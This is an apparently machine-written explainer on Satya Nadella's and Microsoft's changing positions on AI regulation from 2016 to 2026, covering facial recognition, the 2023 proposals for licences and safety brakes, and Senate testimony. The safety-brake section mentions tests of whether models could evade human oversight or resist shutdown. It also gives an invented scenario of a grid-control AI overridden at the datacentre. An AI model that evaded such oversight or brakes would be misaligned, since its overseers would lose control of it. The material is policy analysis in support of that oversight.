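# Satya Nadella on AI Regulation

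## Nadella's role and his views before 2023

Satya Nadella is the chairman and chief executive of Microsoft, the American software and cloud computing company. He has spoken about how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) since 2016, and for most of that time he has favoured rules in general terms without saying what they should contain. Microsoft's detailed proposals have come from its president, Brad Smith, and his policy staff. "Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future" (the 2023 Blueprint), a Microsoft policy paper published in May 2023 with a foreword by Smith, proposed government licences for highly capable AI models and safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure. Nadella's own statements became more specific in autumn 2026, when he spoke about the pace of development, outside evaluators and an emergency brake.

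### Who speaks for Microsoft

Nadella trained as a computer scientist and joined Microsoft in 1992. He was running its cloud and enterprise division when he became chief executive in February 2014, and he also became chair in June 2021, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator. Smith joined in 1993 and became general counsel in 2001. He has been president since September 2015 and vice chair since 2021.

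The division of work between Nadella and Smith dates from Smith's promotion in 2015. In his announcement, quoted by Fortune (2015), Nadella listed government affairs and public policy among the duties of Smith's teams, along with the company's legal work. Smith would continue to report to Nadella. *Brad Smith*, a profile by the business research group The Conference Board, says he represents Microsoft publicly on AI, privacy, cybersecurity and other social questions, with a staff of roughly 2,000.

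Smith is usually the one who explains what Microsoft wants from lawmakers. In July 2026 he complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, *Brad Smith*, 2026), and in October he called for "real and effective safety standards" (AFP, *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards*, 2026). Since Smith answers to Nadella, it is reasonable to assume that Nadella accepts the main points of Smith's proposals, but not to attribute Smith's wording to Nadella. Press coverage can make that mistake easy. For example, the headline of The Irish Times' *AI’s impact on jobs market may take 25 years to play out* (2026) calls Smith "Microsoft chief".

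### How rules would reach Microsoft's business

Microsoft has four stakes in AI. The largest is Azure, which rents out computing power from Microsoft's datacentres. Nadella told investors that Microsoft's revenue had exceeded $331 billion in the year to June 2026, and that Azure's had passed $100 billion. The company also sells AI applications, chiefly its Copilot assistants, and develops its own AI models. Finally, it has a long-term partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft owns 25% of OpenAI and has committed $13 billion in funding to it, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of the annual report. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* shows that the two holdings together added $2 billion to Microsoft's net income in one quarter.

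A licence requirement for the datacentres that train the largest models would apply to Azure. Microsoft would have to qualify, and perhaps check what its customers were training, though a smaller cloud company would have more trouble paying for the same paperwork. A rule about applications, such as one requiring a person to review certain AI outputs, would change how Copilot works and what customers can do with it. Microsoft lists required human review among the business risks in its annual report. Tests or licences for model developers could delay both Microsoft's own models and OpenAI's. A delay at OpenAI would hold up the Microsoft products that use its models and could reduce the computing that OpenAI buys from Azure.

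Microsoft therefore has commercial reasons both to support and to oppose regulation. Rules cost it money, but they may cost its competitors more, and because it sells to hospitals, banks and governments, it has reason to want customers to trust AI.

### Laws, standards and voluntary commitments

Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counts as frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Anyone writing a law about frontier models has to define them by something measurable, such as the amount of computing used in training.

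A law binds everyone it covers, whether they agree with it or not, and the state can punish those who break it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a law that took effect in May 2018 and gives people rights over their personal data.

In *How Microsoft Is Sparking a Crucial Conversation on Facial Recognition Technology*, the human rights scholar Michael Posner (2018) urged companies to develop shared standards and metrics for facial recognition that are consistent with human rights principles. Companies agree on industry standards of this kind among themselves or through a standards body, and the standards are binding only if a law or contract makes them so.

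A voluntary commitment is weaker still, because a single company makes it and can drop it. Microsoft made one when it extended GDPR rights to its users worldwide, including those in countries where no law required it to.

The differences matter for reading Nadella, who often speaks of "principles", "guidelines" or "regulation" without adding which kind of rule he has in mind.

### The 2016 essay

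Nadella set out his early views in "The Partnership of the Future", an essay published by the online magazine Slate on 28 June 2016. He thought it was less productive to argue over whether AI was good or evil than to debate the values of the people and institutions building it. He then gave six principles for AI, which Coppock reproduced in full in *Satya Nadella*.

Nadella addressed all six principles to the people who design AI. None mentions a legislature, a regulator or a penalty. Designers can follow each principle on their own up to a point, and the last column of the table lists what a law would have to add. That column is inferred from the principles, not taken from Nadella.

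| AI must... | What designers can do themselves | What would need a law |
|---|---|---|
| assist humanity | Build robots that take over dangerous work, such as mining, and respect human autonomy | A duty on employers to keep workers out of that danger |
| be transparent | Make systems whose workings people can understand | A right to an explanation for anyone a system affects |
| maximise efficiency without destroying dignity | Involve a wider range of people in the design | A public say that a company cannot withdraw |
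| protect privacy intelligently | Build in protections for personal and group information | Rights over data that hold against every company |
| have algorithmic accountability | Make it possible for people to undo unintended harm | Liability for harm that nobody can undo |
| guard against bias | Do proper and representative research | A ban on discriminatory decisions, with a remedy for victims |

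The principle on dignity comes closest to a political claim. In it, Nadella wrote that "the tech industry should not dictate the values and virtues of this future." He proposed involving more people, and more diverse people, in the design of AI systems, but the company would still decide whom to ask and how much weight to give their answers.

He added four requirements for people: empathy, education, creativity, and judgment and accountability. These concern the abilities people will need in an economy full of AI, and have little to do with regulation. According to TechSmart's (2016) paraphrase of the essay, the most important next step was to agree on an ethical and empathic framework for AI design.

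Some coverage overstated what Nadella had proposed. ASU News' *In the news* (2016), from Arizona State University, credited him with proposing "a more comprehensive structure of rules for A.I. governance". The headline of Boyle (2016), *Microsoft’s CEO lays out his 10 Laws of AI*, borrowed the word "laws" from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose Three Laws of Robotics Nadella had cited. Nadella offered his list as principles and goals for discussion, as Digital Trends' *Microsoft CEO’s 10 Laws for AI (and humans, too)* pointed out, and not as proposals for statutes. MIT Technology Review called his concerns "noble and rational" but late, since algorithms were already shaping daily life and technology leaders should have addressed the matter earlier.

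Nadella's remarks over the following months support the narrower reading. At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 29 June 2016, the day after the essay appeared, the interviewer Walter Isaacson asked him whether AI would eliminate jobs. Nadella expected "massive displacement" but said the real need was for "guidelines for the creators of AI", as Huddleston and Murray (2016) reported in *CEO Daily*. He said those guidelines should secure, among other things, trust, transparency and "the ability to take back control", a very general precursor to the emergency brake he would speak of ten years later.

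In September Quartz asked him what had come of the principles in practice. He said that his first job was to lay them out inside Microsoft and make developers conscious of them, as the company had done with design principles for user interfaces, and that he did not want to keep a scorecard. He said that if an image recognition service was biased, Microsoft should answer for it as it does for bugs, and retrain the system. He was more reserved about what customers did with such a service, saying that Microsoft would not be their "censors". He did not bring up a law on the use of AI, which would address customers' conduct. He took the same line in May 2017 at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, where he said that trust in technology "starts with us taking accountability" (Fortune, 2017).

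### Privacy and facial recognition, 2018 to 2020

In June 2018, it became hard for Microsoft to avoid the question of how its customers used AI. During the public outcry over the separation of immigrant families at the US border, people noticed an old Microsoft marketing post about a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that detains and deports migrants. The post mentioned that the agency might use facial recognition. Microsoft replied that the contract covered email, calendars and similar office work, not facial recognition, but some critics still wanted it to cancel the contract.

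Smith responded by asking for a law. He made the case in Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018), a blog post published on 13 July, which *Microsoft President* (Vanian, 2018) covered the same day. He gave two main reasons why companies could not settle the matter alone. First, in a democracy, elected representatives should weigh public safety against freedom, and it made more sense for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate a government. Second, if one company refused to sell the technology for a harmful use, a competitor could make the sale, and the harm would still happen.

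Smith then asked Congress to set up a bipartisan expert commission and gave lawmakers eight questions to start from. He asked whether police use should require human oversight, whether civilians should oversee use for national security, and how to prevent racial profiling. He also asked whether shops and other businesses should have to post notices or obtain consent before collecting images of faces. The remaining questions were about minimum levels of accuracy, a right to know which identified photos a company holds, and legal redress for people whom a system misidentifies. Microsoft promised to work on bias and publish principles for the technology, and Smith disclosed that the company had already turned down some customers' requests because of the risk to human rights.

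This was far more specific than anything Nadella had said about regulation, although most of it consisted of questions rather than proposed legal text. Smith went further in a speech on 6 December 2018, calling for legislation that would let impartial groups test facial recognition services for accuracy and bias. He argued that only minimum legal standards could prevent a "race to the bottom" among sellers.

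Nadella used the same image seven weeks later, on 24 January 2019, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. He said that the market did not discriminate between right and wrong uses of facial recognition. *Privacy is a human right, we need a GDPR for the world* (Parker, 2019) quotes him as welcoming "any regulation that helps the marketplace not be a race to the bottom". A Reuters report, *Microsoft welcomes regulation on facial recognition technology* (DiNapoli, 2019), has "regulation" without "any". Business Standard adds the remark that "self regulation only goes so far". The reports agree on the substance, and Nadella does not name a bill, an agency or a particular duty in any of them.

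Nadella called the GDPR, an existing privacy law, "a fantastic start in treating privacy as a human right". He hoped that the United States would do "something similar" and that the world would converge on "a common standard". Parker's headline presents this as a demand for "a GDPR for the world", which is stronger than a hope for convergence. The article's opening also overstates his remarks, describing him as calling for new global norms on privacy, data and AI. Parker's quotations support this for privacy, but the only AI topic they cover is facial recognition, and there Nadella spoke of the marketplace, not global norms.

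Silicon Republic's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella calls for facial recognition regulation* described him as echoing Smith, and the dates support this. Smith published the long text on facial recognition and Nadella endorsed its main point in a sentence or two, a pattern that continued later. Nadella inherited Microsoft's position on privacy, since the company had called for a national US privacy law in 2005, nine years before he became chief executive.

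The 2016 essay is a partial exception to this pattern, because Nadella wrote the detailed text himself. Microsoft did not publish a set of company principles until 2018, in the book *The Future Computed*, and four of those six principles (fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability) closely match his. Nadella and Smith seem to have divided the work more by subject than by level of detail. Nadella was fairly specific about how engineers should build AI, but he left it to Smith to say what legislators should enact.

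Nusca (2020) interviewed Nadella in *The Conversation*, published on 17 February 2020, and asked how Microsoft should be regulated. Nadella replied that the company could not wait for regulators and had to ask, "How do we regulate ourselves?" He gave the example of Microsoft's decision to offer GDPR rights worldwide, and said he hoped the United States would follow with a federal privacy law. He compared technology with food, which people trust partly because of safety laws, and said that trust in technology would also require both good internal processes and laws.

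Later in the interview he praised the Americans with Disabilities Act because it does not leave wheelchair ramps to each company's choice. Smith had used much the same reasoning about facial recognition in 2018, but Nadella did not extend it to AI. On AI ethics, he talked about diverse teams and engineering processes, and about legislation he said only that there would be "laws and regulations that society has to come up with".

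## Microsoft's 2023 proposals for licences and safety brakes

Microsoft published its 2023 Blueprint, *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), on 25 May. The week before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress to require licences for the most capable AI models, and Microsoft endorsed his request in the paper. In the foreword, Smith credited Nadella's 2016 essay with setting the company's course on AI, but attributed none of the proposals for lawmakers to Nadella.

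The paper makes five points:

1. Governments and companies should build on existing safety frameworks, starting with the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had completed in January 2023.
2. The law should require safety brakes in AI systems that control critical infrastructure.
3. Lawmakers should set different rules for AI applications, for the models behind them and for the datacentres that run the models.
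4. Companies should be more open about their AI systems, and academics and non-profit groups should get better access to AI and computing power.
5. Governments, companies and non-profit groups should work together to use AI against the social problems that new technology brings.

Most of the new law that Microsoft wanted concerns safety brakes and the licensing of models and datacentres.

### Safety brakes

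Microsoft borrowed the idea of safety brakes from older machines. In 1854 the inventor Elisha Otis cut the cable of his lift in front of a crowd, and a brake caught the car. Building codes later required such brakes. Microsoft wanted the law to require similar brakes for AI that controls electricity grids, water systems, emergency responses or city traffic.

The government would decide which systems need a brake. US authorities recognise 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, but many AI systems in those sectors, such as a power company's customer service chatbot, carry little risk and would be exempt. Microsoft suggested starting with systems that affect large networks, process or direct physical inputs and outputs, act at least partly on their own, and could do large-scale harm.

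Developers would have to design the brake into the system. The brake would need to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or switch off the AI if it behaved in an unintended way. Smith gave this duty to operators in the foreword, but the detailed proposal and his Senate testimony that September assigned it to developers.

Operators, such as power companies, would test the system regularly in the setting where they used it, rather than rely only on a general safety test of the model. They would have to test each component as well as the whole, and be able to prove that people stay in control at all times. That standard would be hard to meet. Elsewhere in the paper, Microsoft admitted that developers had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's abilities only by releasing it to users, so an operator could not realistically test for everything a model might do. Proving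 that the brake works whatever the model does would be more achievable.

Finally, these systems could run only in licensed datacentres. A brake inside an application may fail along with the application, so to get a licence, the datacentre operator would have to build in a separate way to intervene, using its control of the machines.

Microsoft also considered whether a more capable AI could work around its brakes. It cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, which had concluded that neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's model Claude could evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. The tests covered only the models of early 2023. Microsoft accepted that testing had to continue, and gave this as a reason to regulate frontier models themselves.

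### Licensing

Microsoft divided AI into three layers for legal purposes, with applications at the top, models beneath them and datacentres at the bottom. For applications, such as ChatGPT or a bank's program for assessing loans, Microsoft mostly wanted agencies and courts to enforce existing law. For example, a bank that must not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages must not do so with AI either. Microsoft proposed that a new regulator license the most capable models and the datacentres that develop and run them.

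Only "highly capable" models would need a licence, and Microsoft did not specify an exact threshold. It described two ways to set one. A regulator could measure the computing power used in training, which is fairly easy but becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing. Or it could define the abilities that matter for safety and security and test for them, an approach that would last longer but needed more research. Microsoft suggested starting with computing power and moving to abilities soon afterwards.

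Before releasing a model, a developer would notify the regulator of any large training run, assess the model for dangerous or surprising abilities, and have experts inside and outside the company test it. A diagram in the 2023 Blueprint puts the licence after these checks, although the text refers to a licence "to develop or deploy" a model. Once licensed, the developer could offer the model for permitted uses in a licensed datacentre, but would have to keep monitoring the model and share safety information with the regulator. The controls on the model's use would depend on the remaining risk and on how well users and regulators could manage that risk.

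A datacentre operator would need a licence of its own, which would cover cybersecurity, physical security, safety architecture and possibly compliance with export controls. Microsoft modelled the operator's duties towards customers on those of banks, which must verify who their customers are, assess the risk they pose and watch for suspicious transactions. The operator would have to know who was using a model for sensitive purposes. It could help the regulator check that developers had the right licences, and it might have to report any use of computing that looked like a large training run. Microsoft left open which company should collect the customer's details when several are involved.

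Microsoft called the whole scheme KY3C, short for knowing your cloud, customers and content. "Knowing the cloud" means developers must use licensed datacentres, and "knowing the content" means people can tell when AI has made a video or recording.

### An invented example: a model for a city's electricity grid

Suppose a developer plans a model large enough to need a licence. It rents space in a licensed datacentre and notifies the regulator before training starts. The datacentre operator verifies the developer's identity and reports the training run. The developer then finds through its own checks that the model is unusually good at writing software for industrial machinery. Outside experts test whether the model could help a saboteur, the developer restricts the requests the model will answer, and the regulator grants a licence to deploy it.

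A city's electricity company wants to use the model to balance supply and demand by switching lines and batteries on and off. The system would affect a large network, control physical equipment, work partly on its own and be able to black out the city, so the government requires a safety brake. The firm that builds the control system adds a program that compares each of the model's commands with fixed limits and disconnects the model if a command exceeds them. The electricity company tests the program on a simulated grid. It also rehearses a shutdown with its engineers, who must be able to run the grid without the model.

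One hot evening a faulty sensor indicates that demand has collapsed, and the model starts taking batteries off the grid. The program that should stop it relies on the same sensor, so it detects nothing wrong. An engineer notices the problem and presses the stop button, but the application has frozen. She calls the datacentre, where staff cut the model's connection to the grid, and her colleagues switch the batteries back on by hand.

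The datacentre can help here because its controls do not depend on the sensor or the frozen application. But someone still has to notice the fault in time, and Microsoft proposed no limit on how long a datacentre could take to respond.

### The White House commitments and Smith's testimony

While Congress was considering legislation, the White House obtained promises. On 21 July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments from AI companies, and Microsoft was among the first to adopt them. They covered models more capable than those already on the market, such as GPT-4. Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, sorted them under safety, security and trust:

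- **Safety:** companies would search their own models for dangerous weaknesses, share information about risks with governments and each other, and develop safety standards.
- **Security:** they would guard against hackers and disloyal employees, and reward outsiders who report flaws.
- **Trust:** they would mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, and study the risks to society.

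Microsoft also promised to apply the NIST framework to its own AI work. The testing commitments overlapped with the requirements Microsoft wanted for a licence, but they were voluntary. Smith told the senators that law had to build on them.

He testified on 12 September 2023 in support of a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, which included licences for high-risk AI and an independent oversight body. His written testimony was a little more cautious than the 2023 Blueprint. He wrote that a licensing regime "may require" risk assessments and notice of training runs, and he listed the effect on open-source models among the matters that needed more thought.

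The official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), shows Smith calling licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not sufficient for every problem. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on who would need a licence, and for what, Smith answered that it should mostly be a licence to deploy, perhaps with a duty to tell an independent authority when a training run begins and ends. He compared it with aviation, where the regulator certifies a new Boeing before an airline can fly it. On this view, OpenAI would need a licence before supplying a new model to Microsoft, but Microsoft would not need one to put the model into Office. Such a licence would come too late to stop someone from stealing a dangerous model during training, so the security rules for datacentres would have to prevent that.

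### Would licences protect large companies?

Licences can also keep competitors out. In *Microsoft*, a Fortune article published the same day as the Blueprint, Kahn (2023) reported fears of "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He added that developers of open-source models would be unlikely to meet the know-your-customer rules, because anyone can download such a model and use it for almost anything. The startup Together had proposed training large models on networks of idle computers, including people's laptops, which would bypass the big datacentres.

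William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, testified alongside Smith. He accepted stricter licensing for high-risk uses, but wanted academics and entrepreneurs with good ideas to be able to deploy models "without huge barriers". He said that even very large models fit on a USB drive, so governments could regulate their use more effectively than their creation. Nvidia had its own interest, since it sells chips to developers of all sizes. Ossoff asked how anyone could police a trained model on a device that is not online.

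Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought companies would turn audits and certifications into box-checking exercises that entrench their business models. He wanted liability for harm and outright bans on some uses. His criticism applies to any licence that depends on such checks, though he did not aim it at licences in particular.

Microsoft had answered some of this in the 2023 Blueprint. Licences would cover only a small number of very advanced models. Infrastructure operators and model developers, not just large cloud companies, could build and license their own datacentres, and developers who preferred to rent would have several suppliers. At the hearing, Smith agreed that a licence should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could obtain one.

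This reply is reasonable for most small developers as long as the threshold stays high, but it may not. Smith gave the example of an academic who builds a small open-source model that does only four things well, but which someone could use to create a dangerous virus. If regulators judged models by their abilities, as Microsoft wanted them to eventually, the academic might need a licence too. The right to build a licensed datacentre is also worth little to a company that cannot afford one. Microsoft, which would be well placed to qualify, offered to help governments define the threshold and the licence requirements. Governments need that expertise, but relying on it gives large companies the influence that critics of regulatory capture fear.

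The reply does not resolve the problem of open models. Smith said Microsoft was trying to build safety measures into its datacentres so that open models could run there safely, but people who download a model can run it elsewhere. For a model above the threshold, a developer could probably comply only by keeping the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, private. That might be justified for a very dangerous model, and Microsoft noted that many experts consider keeping weights secret essential for security. But it would still seriously restrict open development, and Microsoft did not explain how to avoid that.

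The objection is much weaker against safety brakes. Whether an AI system needs one depends on what it controls, and an electricity company could in principle put a brake around an open model running in its own licensed datacentre.

### What Nadella said in 2023

Nadella's own remarks that year were much more general. In January, the newspaper Mint published Banerjee and Sruthijith's (2023) interview with him, *Tech regulation should be in national interest*. In February, the headline of Bove (2023), *Microsoft’s CEO says A.I. could help humanity create a ‘utopia’*, reported his warning that "runaway AI" could be a big problem. Neither the interview's title nor this warning refers to a particular rule.

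He went into more detail in an interview with Time on 8 May. *Microsoft’s CEO Responds to Concerns About AI* (Semuels, 2023) reported that he rejected calls to stop developing AI. He said companies should "take responsibility as purveyors of this technology before regulation" and then expect regulation to come, with governments making the final decisions. Semuels also reported that Microsoft and Google had lobbied to keep general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, out of the European Union's AI Act. Nadella said he was not familiar with what Microsoft was doing there, and that the company would work within European law.

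Seventeen days later, Microsoft called for the United States to require licences for the most capable of these models. The two positions are compatible, since a rule for a few frontier models is narrower than one for all general-purpose AI. Still, Microsoft was more willing to support regulation that it had helped design.

On 13 September, the day after Smith's testimony, Nadella attended a closed-door Senate forum on AI. *Top U.S. tech leaders at Senate meeting agree AI regulation is needed* (Hemmadi, 2023) lists Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the other attendees. The executives "loosely endorsed" government regulation, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), but there was little consensus on what it should look like. That endorsement does not show what Nadella thought of licensing.

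When Nadella received an award from the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin on 17 October, he said of AI that if people lost control of a very powerful new technology, "then that's a problem". Business Insider's *Microsoft's CEO on one of the biggest philosophical questions about AI* (2023) reports that he compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, which people had learned to use with "lots of rules, lots of regulations, and a lot of safety standards". He thought developers should consider unintended consequences before they arise.

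When Nadella was asked about an AI arms race with China, Windows Central quoted him as saying that "some level of global governance will be required". The headline of Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella compares the advent of AI to the birth* (2023) presents this as a call for "global regulation", and the article compares what he wanted to the International Atomic Energy Agency. "Governance" is a broader term than "regulation" and can include non-binding standards and agreements. Even an international agency would differ from the national licences that Microsoft had proposed.

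In November Nadella spoke at a business summit in San Francisco held alongside the meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) countries. The remarks that Liedtke and Ortutay (2023) quote are about people using ordinary language to work with computers, although the headline, *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella sets record straight on AI in Biden summit*, suggests a policy statement. Altman, not Nadella, acknowledged the need for guardrails.

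Nadella did not endorse licensing in any of these remarks. His comparison with aeroplanes came closest, because regulators certify aircraft before airlines can fly them. Smith had used the same comparison five weeks earlier to argue for licences, but Nadella used it only to make the general point that people can control powerful technology with rules.

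## Global rules and public consent, January 2024 to August 2026

### Davos, January 2024

On 16 January 2024, Nadella discussed AI with Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, at its annual meeting in Davos. He was more specific about regulation than he had been in 2023. The Forum published a machine-made transcript with a few errors. For example, it quotes him as saying that the world will not "put up any wall" with careless companies, while Kelly's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he's 'optimistic' about the future of AI* has "put up any more".

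Nadella began by saying the industry's biggest lesson was to consider a technology's unintended consequences along with its benefits, "as opposed to waiting for the unintended consequences to show up". He thought the industry's "license to operate" depended on this. He meant public acceptance, not a government licence of the kind Microsoft had proposed in 2023. He later described a similar idea as social permission.

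The next step was engineering, where Nadella said OpenAI and Microsoft had invested heavily in safety work before releasing GPT-4 and other developers were starting to do the same. He added that regulation should increase the benefits to society and reduce the unintended consequences.

He also saw a consensus forming among governments and companies that developers should rigorously evaluate a large general-purpose model, have testers attack it and put guardrails in place before launching it. Rules for applications, as he described it, should depend on the risk, so that health regulations cover AI in health care and financial regulations cover AI in finance. This resembles the 2023 Blueprint's proposals for models and applications, but without the licences.

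Schwab then asked whether Nadella would regulate the inputs to AI or its applications. "I would do both ends of it," Nadella replied. He said deepfakes and bioterrorism were dangers "here and now", and that rules on applications and on the spread of information could deal with them. For inputs, the danger was that AI would begin to improve itself and people would lose control of it, so he wanted safety measures and regulation in place "before anybody uses lots of compute to produce something".

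This is much closer to licensing than anything he had said in 2023. A rule that applies before a large training run would take effect even earlier than the deployment licence Smith had described to the Senate four months before. But Nadella did not say how much computing counts as "lots". He also did not say whether developers would need permission, or would only have to notify someone or follow set precautions. The Forum's own summary, *Microsoft’s CEO on AI and limiting ‘unintended consequences’* (Letzing, 2024), leaves out the idea of a rule before training. It describes internal scrutiny for models and regulation only for applications.

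### The report of a global agency

Schwab had also asked whether AI needed something like COP, the United Nations' annual climate conference, or the International Energy Agency, and whether that was realistic. Nadella called it "very desirable", because AI raised global challenges that "require global norms and global standards". Without them, he said, it would be hard to contain the technology, enforce anything or make progress on some of the core research. He did not explain the point about enforcement, but presumably he meant that a developer who disliked one country's rules could move to another.

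He then said, "I don't know whether there's a new agency", and added that officials in all the capitals he visited were discussing much the same solutions. If so, countries could pass similar laws without setting up a common body.

Murphy's *Microsoft boss backs AI for global good* reported that Nadella "backed the creation of a global agency to oversee regulation of AI". This has some basis, since Nadella said "very desirable" in reply to a question that named an agency. But the article omits his doubt about a new agency, and the reasons he gave supported shared norms and standards. Kelly more accurately reports that he found a global regulatory approach desirable, but her opening sentence says he asked countries to embrace "a set of industry standards", which is narrower than what he said.

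### Whether to wait for harm

Eight months earlier, on 3 May 2023, Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, had given what looks like the opposite advice. He told a World Economic Forum panel in Geneva that governments should not regulate AI "until we see some meaningful harm that is actually happening". As an example, he said governments began to require driving licences only after dozens of people had died in accidents. He thought this was right, because lawmakers who acted when there were only two cars on the road would have got the rules wrong. The Sociable's *Microsoft CEO contradicts his own chief economist* (2024) compares the two men's remarks.

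Schwarz said that AI "clearly" needed regulation and that he was confident bad actors would do real damage with the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (2023). Fox Business' *Microsoft executive warns AI will cause 'real damage' in the wrong hands* reports that he proposed that lawmakers, once harm appears, ask whether the harm a rule would stop outweighs the good it would prevent.

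Nadella's remark about unintended consequences was about companies, while Schwarz was advising lawmakers, so their views conflict much less than they appear to. A company can look for dangers before it releases a product while a legislature waits to see which dangers need a law. Schwarz also wanted people to be "very careful and very vigilant", as The Sociable's *‘We shouldn’t regulate AI until we see meaningful harm’* (2023) reported. The two could also agree about deepfakes, which were already doing harm by January 2024.

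Nadella and Schwarz cannot both be right about loss of control. Nadella wanted regulation before anyone trained a model that might escape human control. Schwarz thought lawmakers should wait for actual harm and disregard "imaginary scenarios", but the first harm from losing control might be too large to learn from. Microsoft did not adopt Schwarz's advice as policy. Three weeks after he gave it, the company published the 2023 Blueprint, in which it asked for licences and safety brakes as precautions.

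### Deepfakes and India

Later in January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. Lester Holt asked Nadella about them in an interview that NBC broadcast on 30 January. GeekWire's *Asked about Taylor Swift AI deepfake images* printed an excerpt in advance. Nadella said "this is alarming and terrible" and "we have to act", although GeekWire was unsure whether he meant these images, deepfakes in general or both. He spoke first about the guardrails companies should build, then about "convergence on certain norms". He thought law, law enforcement and technology platforms could together govern more than people gave them credit for.

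He did not ask for a new law in the excerpt. The White House had gone further, saying that Congress should consider legislation (Sink, 2024, *White House deplores ‘alarming’ sexually-explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift*). Microsoft had a direct interest because the news site 404 Media had traced the images to a Telegram group whose members often used the company's image generator, Microsoft Designer, among other tools. Microsoft replied that the origin of the images was unclear and that it had strengthened its safety systems as a precaution.

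Thubron's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns that hackers could cause breakdown* reports that Nadella proposed a Geneva Convention for cybersecurity in the same interview. Russian hackers had recently broken into Microsoft's network. The Geneva Conventions are binding international law, whereas on AI he spoke only of norms.

Asked in Mumbai on 7 February about cooperation between India and the United States, Nadella said it was imperative for the two countries to cooperate on "what are the norms, what are the regulations even, instead of fracturing them" (The Pioneer, *Imperative for India, US to cooperate on AI regulation*). He also wanted consensus at the multilateral level. The news agency PTI, in Rediff Money's *India-US AI Regulation Cooperation* (2024), reported this as a need to cooperate "on framing regulations", which is a little stronger than what he said, since he put norms first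 and regulations second. In September 2026 he also asked for norms between the United States and China.

### What became of licensing

Microsoft stopped asking for licences without formally withdrawing the proposal. In September 2023 Smith had called the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which included licences, "a strong and positive step". The change is clearest in his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. By then Donald Trump was president again and had largely reversed his predecessor's AI policy. According to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025), beating China had replaced safety and civil rights as the priority in Washington.

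Smith, in *Winning the AI race*, his written testimony, gave Congress three priorities:

- **Innovation:** faster permits for datacentres and power lines, half a million new electricians over ten years, and more money for basic research.
- **Diffusion:** training people to use AI, and wider use of it by government.
- **Exports:** getting American AI to friendly countries before China gets there.

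He mentioned neither licences nor safety brakes.

Smith was more direct when he answered questions. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked how much harm a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's would do. Altman, who had asked Congress in 2023 to require licences, said it would be "disastrous". Smith agreed and warned against "these pre-approval requirements, including at state levels", which he thought would slow innovation (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

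A licence to deploy a model is a pre-approval requirement, and twenty months earlier Smith had called licensing indispensable in some high-risk cases. The two statements are compatible if Smith opposed only the heavy-handed process Cruz asked about and still wanted a light one for a handful of frontier models. But he did not make that exception, and a senator who knew only his answer would have thought Microsoft opposed licensing.

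Later in the hearing, Senator John Hickenlooper asked how Microsoft checks its Copilot products. Smith said that OpenAI tests its models first. A joint safety board of the two companies then decides whether a model is safe to deploy, and a separate Microsoft board reviews applications. The companies themselves therefore still approved models before release, whereas under the 2023 plan a regulator would have made the final decision on the most capable ones.

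Parts of that plan survived in weaker or narrower forms. Smith supported security standards for datacentres abroad that receive advanced American chips, to keep the chips out of China. These standards resemble the security conditions of a datacentre licence, but they are an export control and do not address dangerous models trained in the United States. He opposed a Biden-era rule that capped how many chips countries such as Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates could buy. The rule would also have limited where Microsoft could expand.

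He agreed that labels on AI-generated content would help consumers, and pointed to a technical standard for them that Microsoft and other companies were developing. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), he also said yes when Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST standards. But he told her that NIST is where standards "go to be adopted", not necessarily where they begin. On that view, companies would write most of the rules, as industry standards.

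Smith's phrase "including at state levels" touched on another dispute, over an attempt by Republicans in Congress to impose a ten-year moratorium on state and city regulation of AI. The Senate struck the moratorium from a large budget bill on 1 July 2025 (Hung, 2026). Smith had objected to state laws requiring approval in advance, but the moratorium would have covered much more, including rules that apply only after release. His answer to Cruz therefore does not show whether Microsoft supported or opposed the moratorium.

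Microsoft was more accommodating in Europe, where the law already existed. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and on 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help them comply. Developers must meet these duties whether or not they sign the code, but *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) explains that signing and following it makes compliance easier to prove. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which matters only to developers of the most advanced models.

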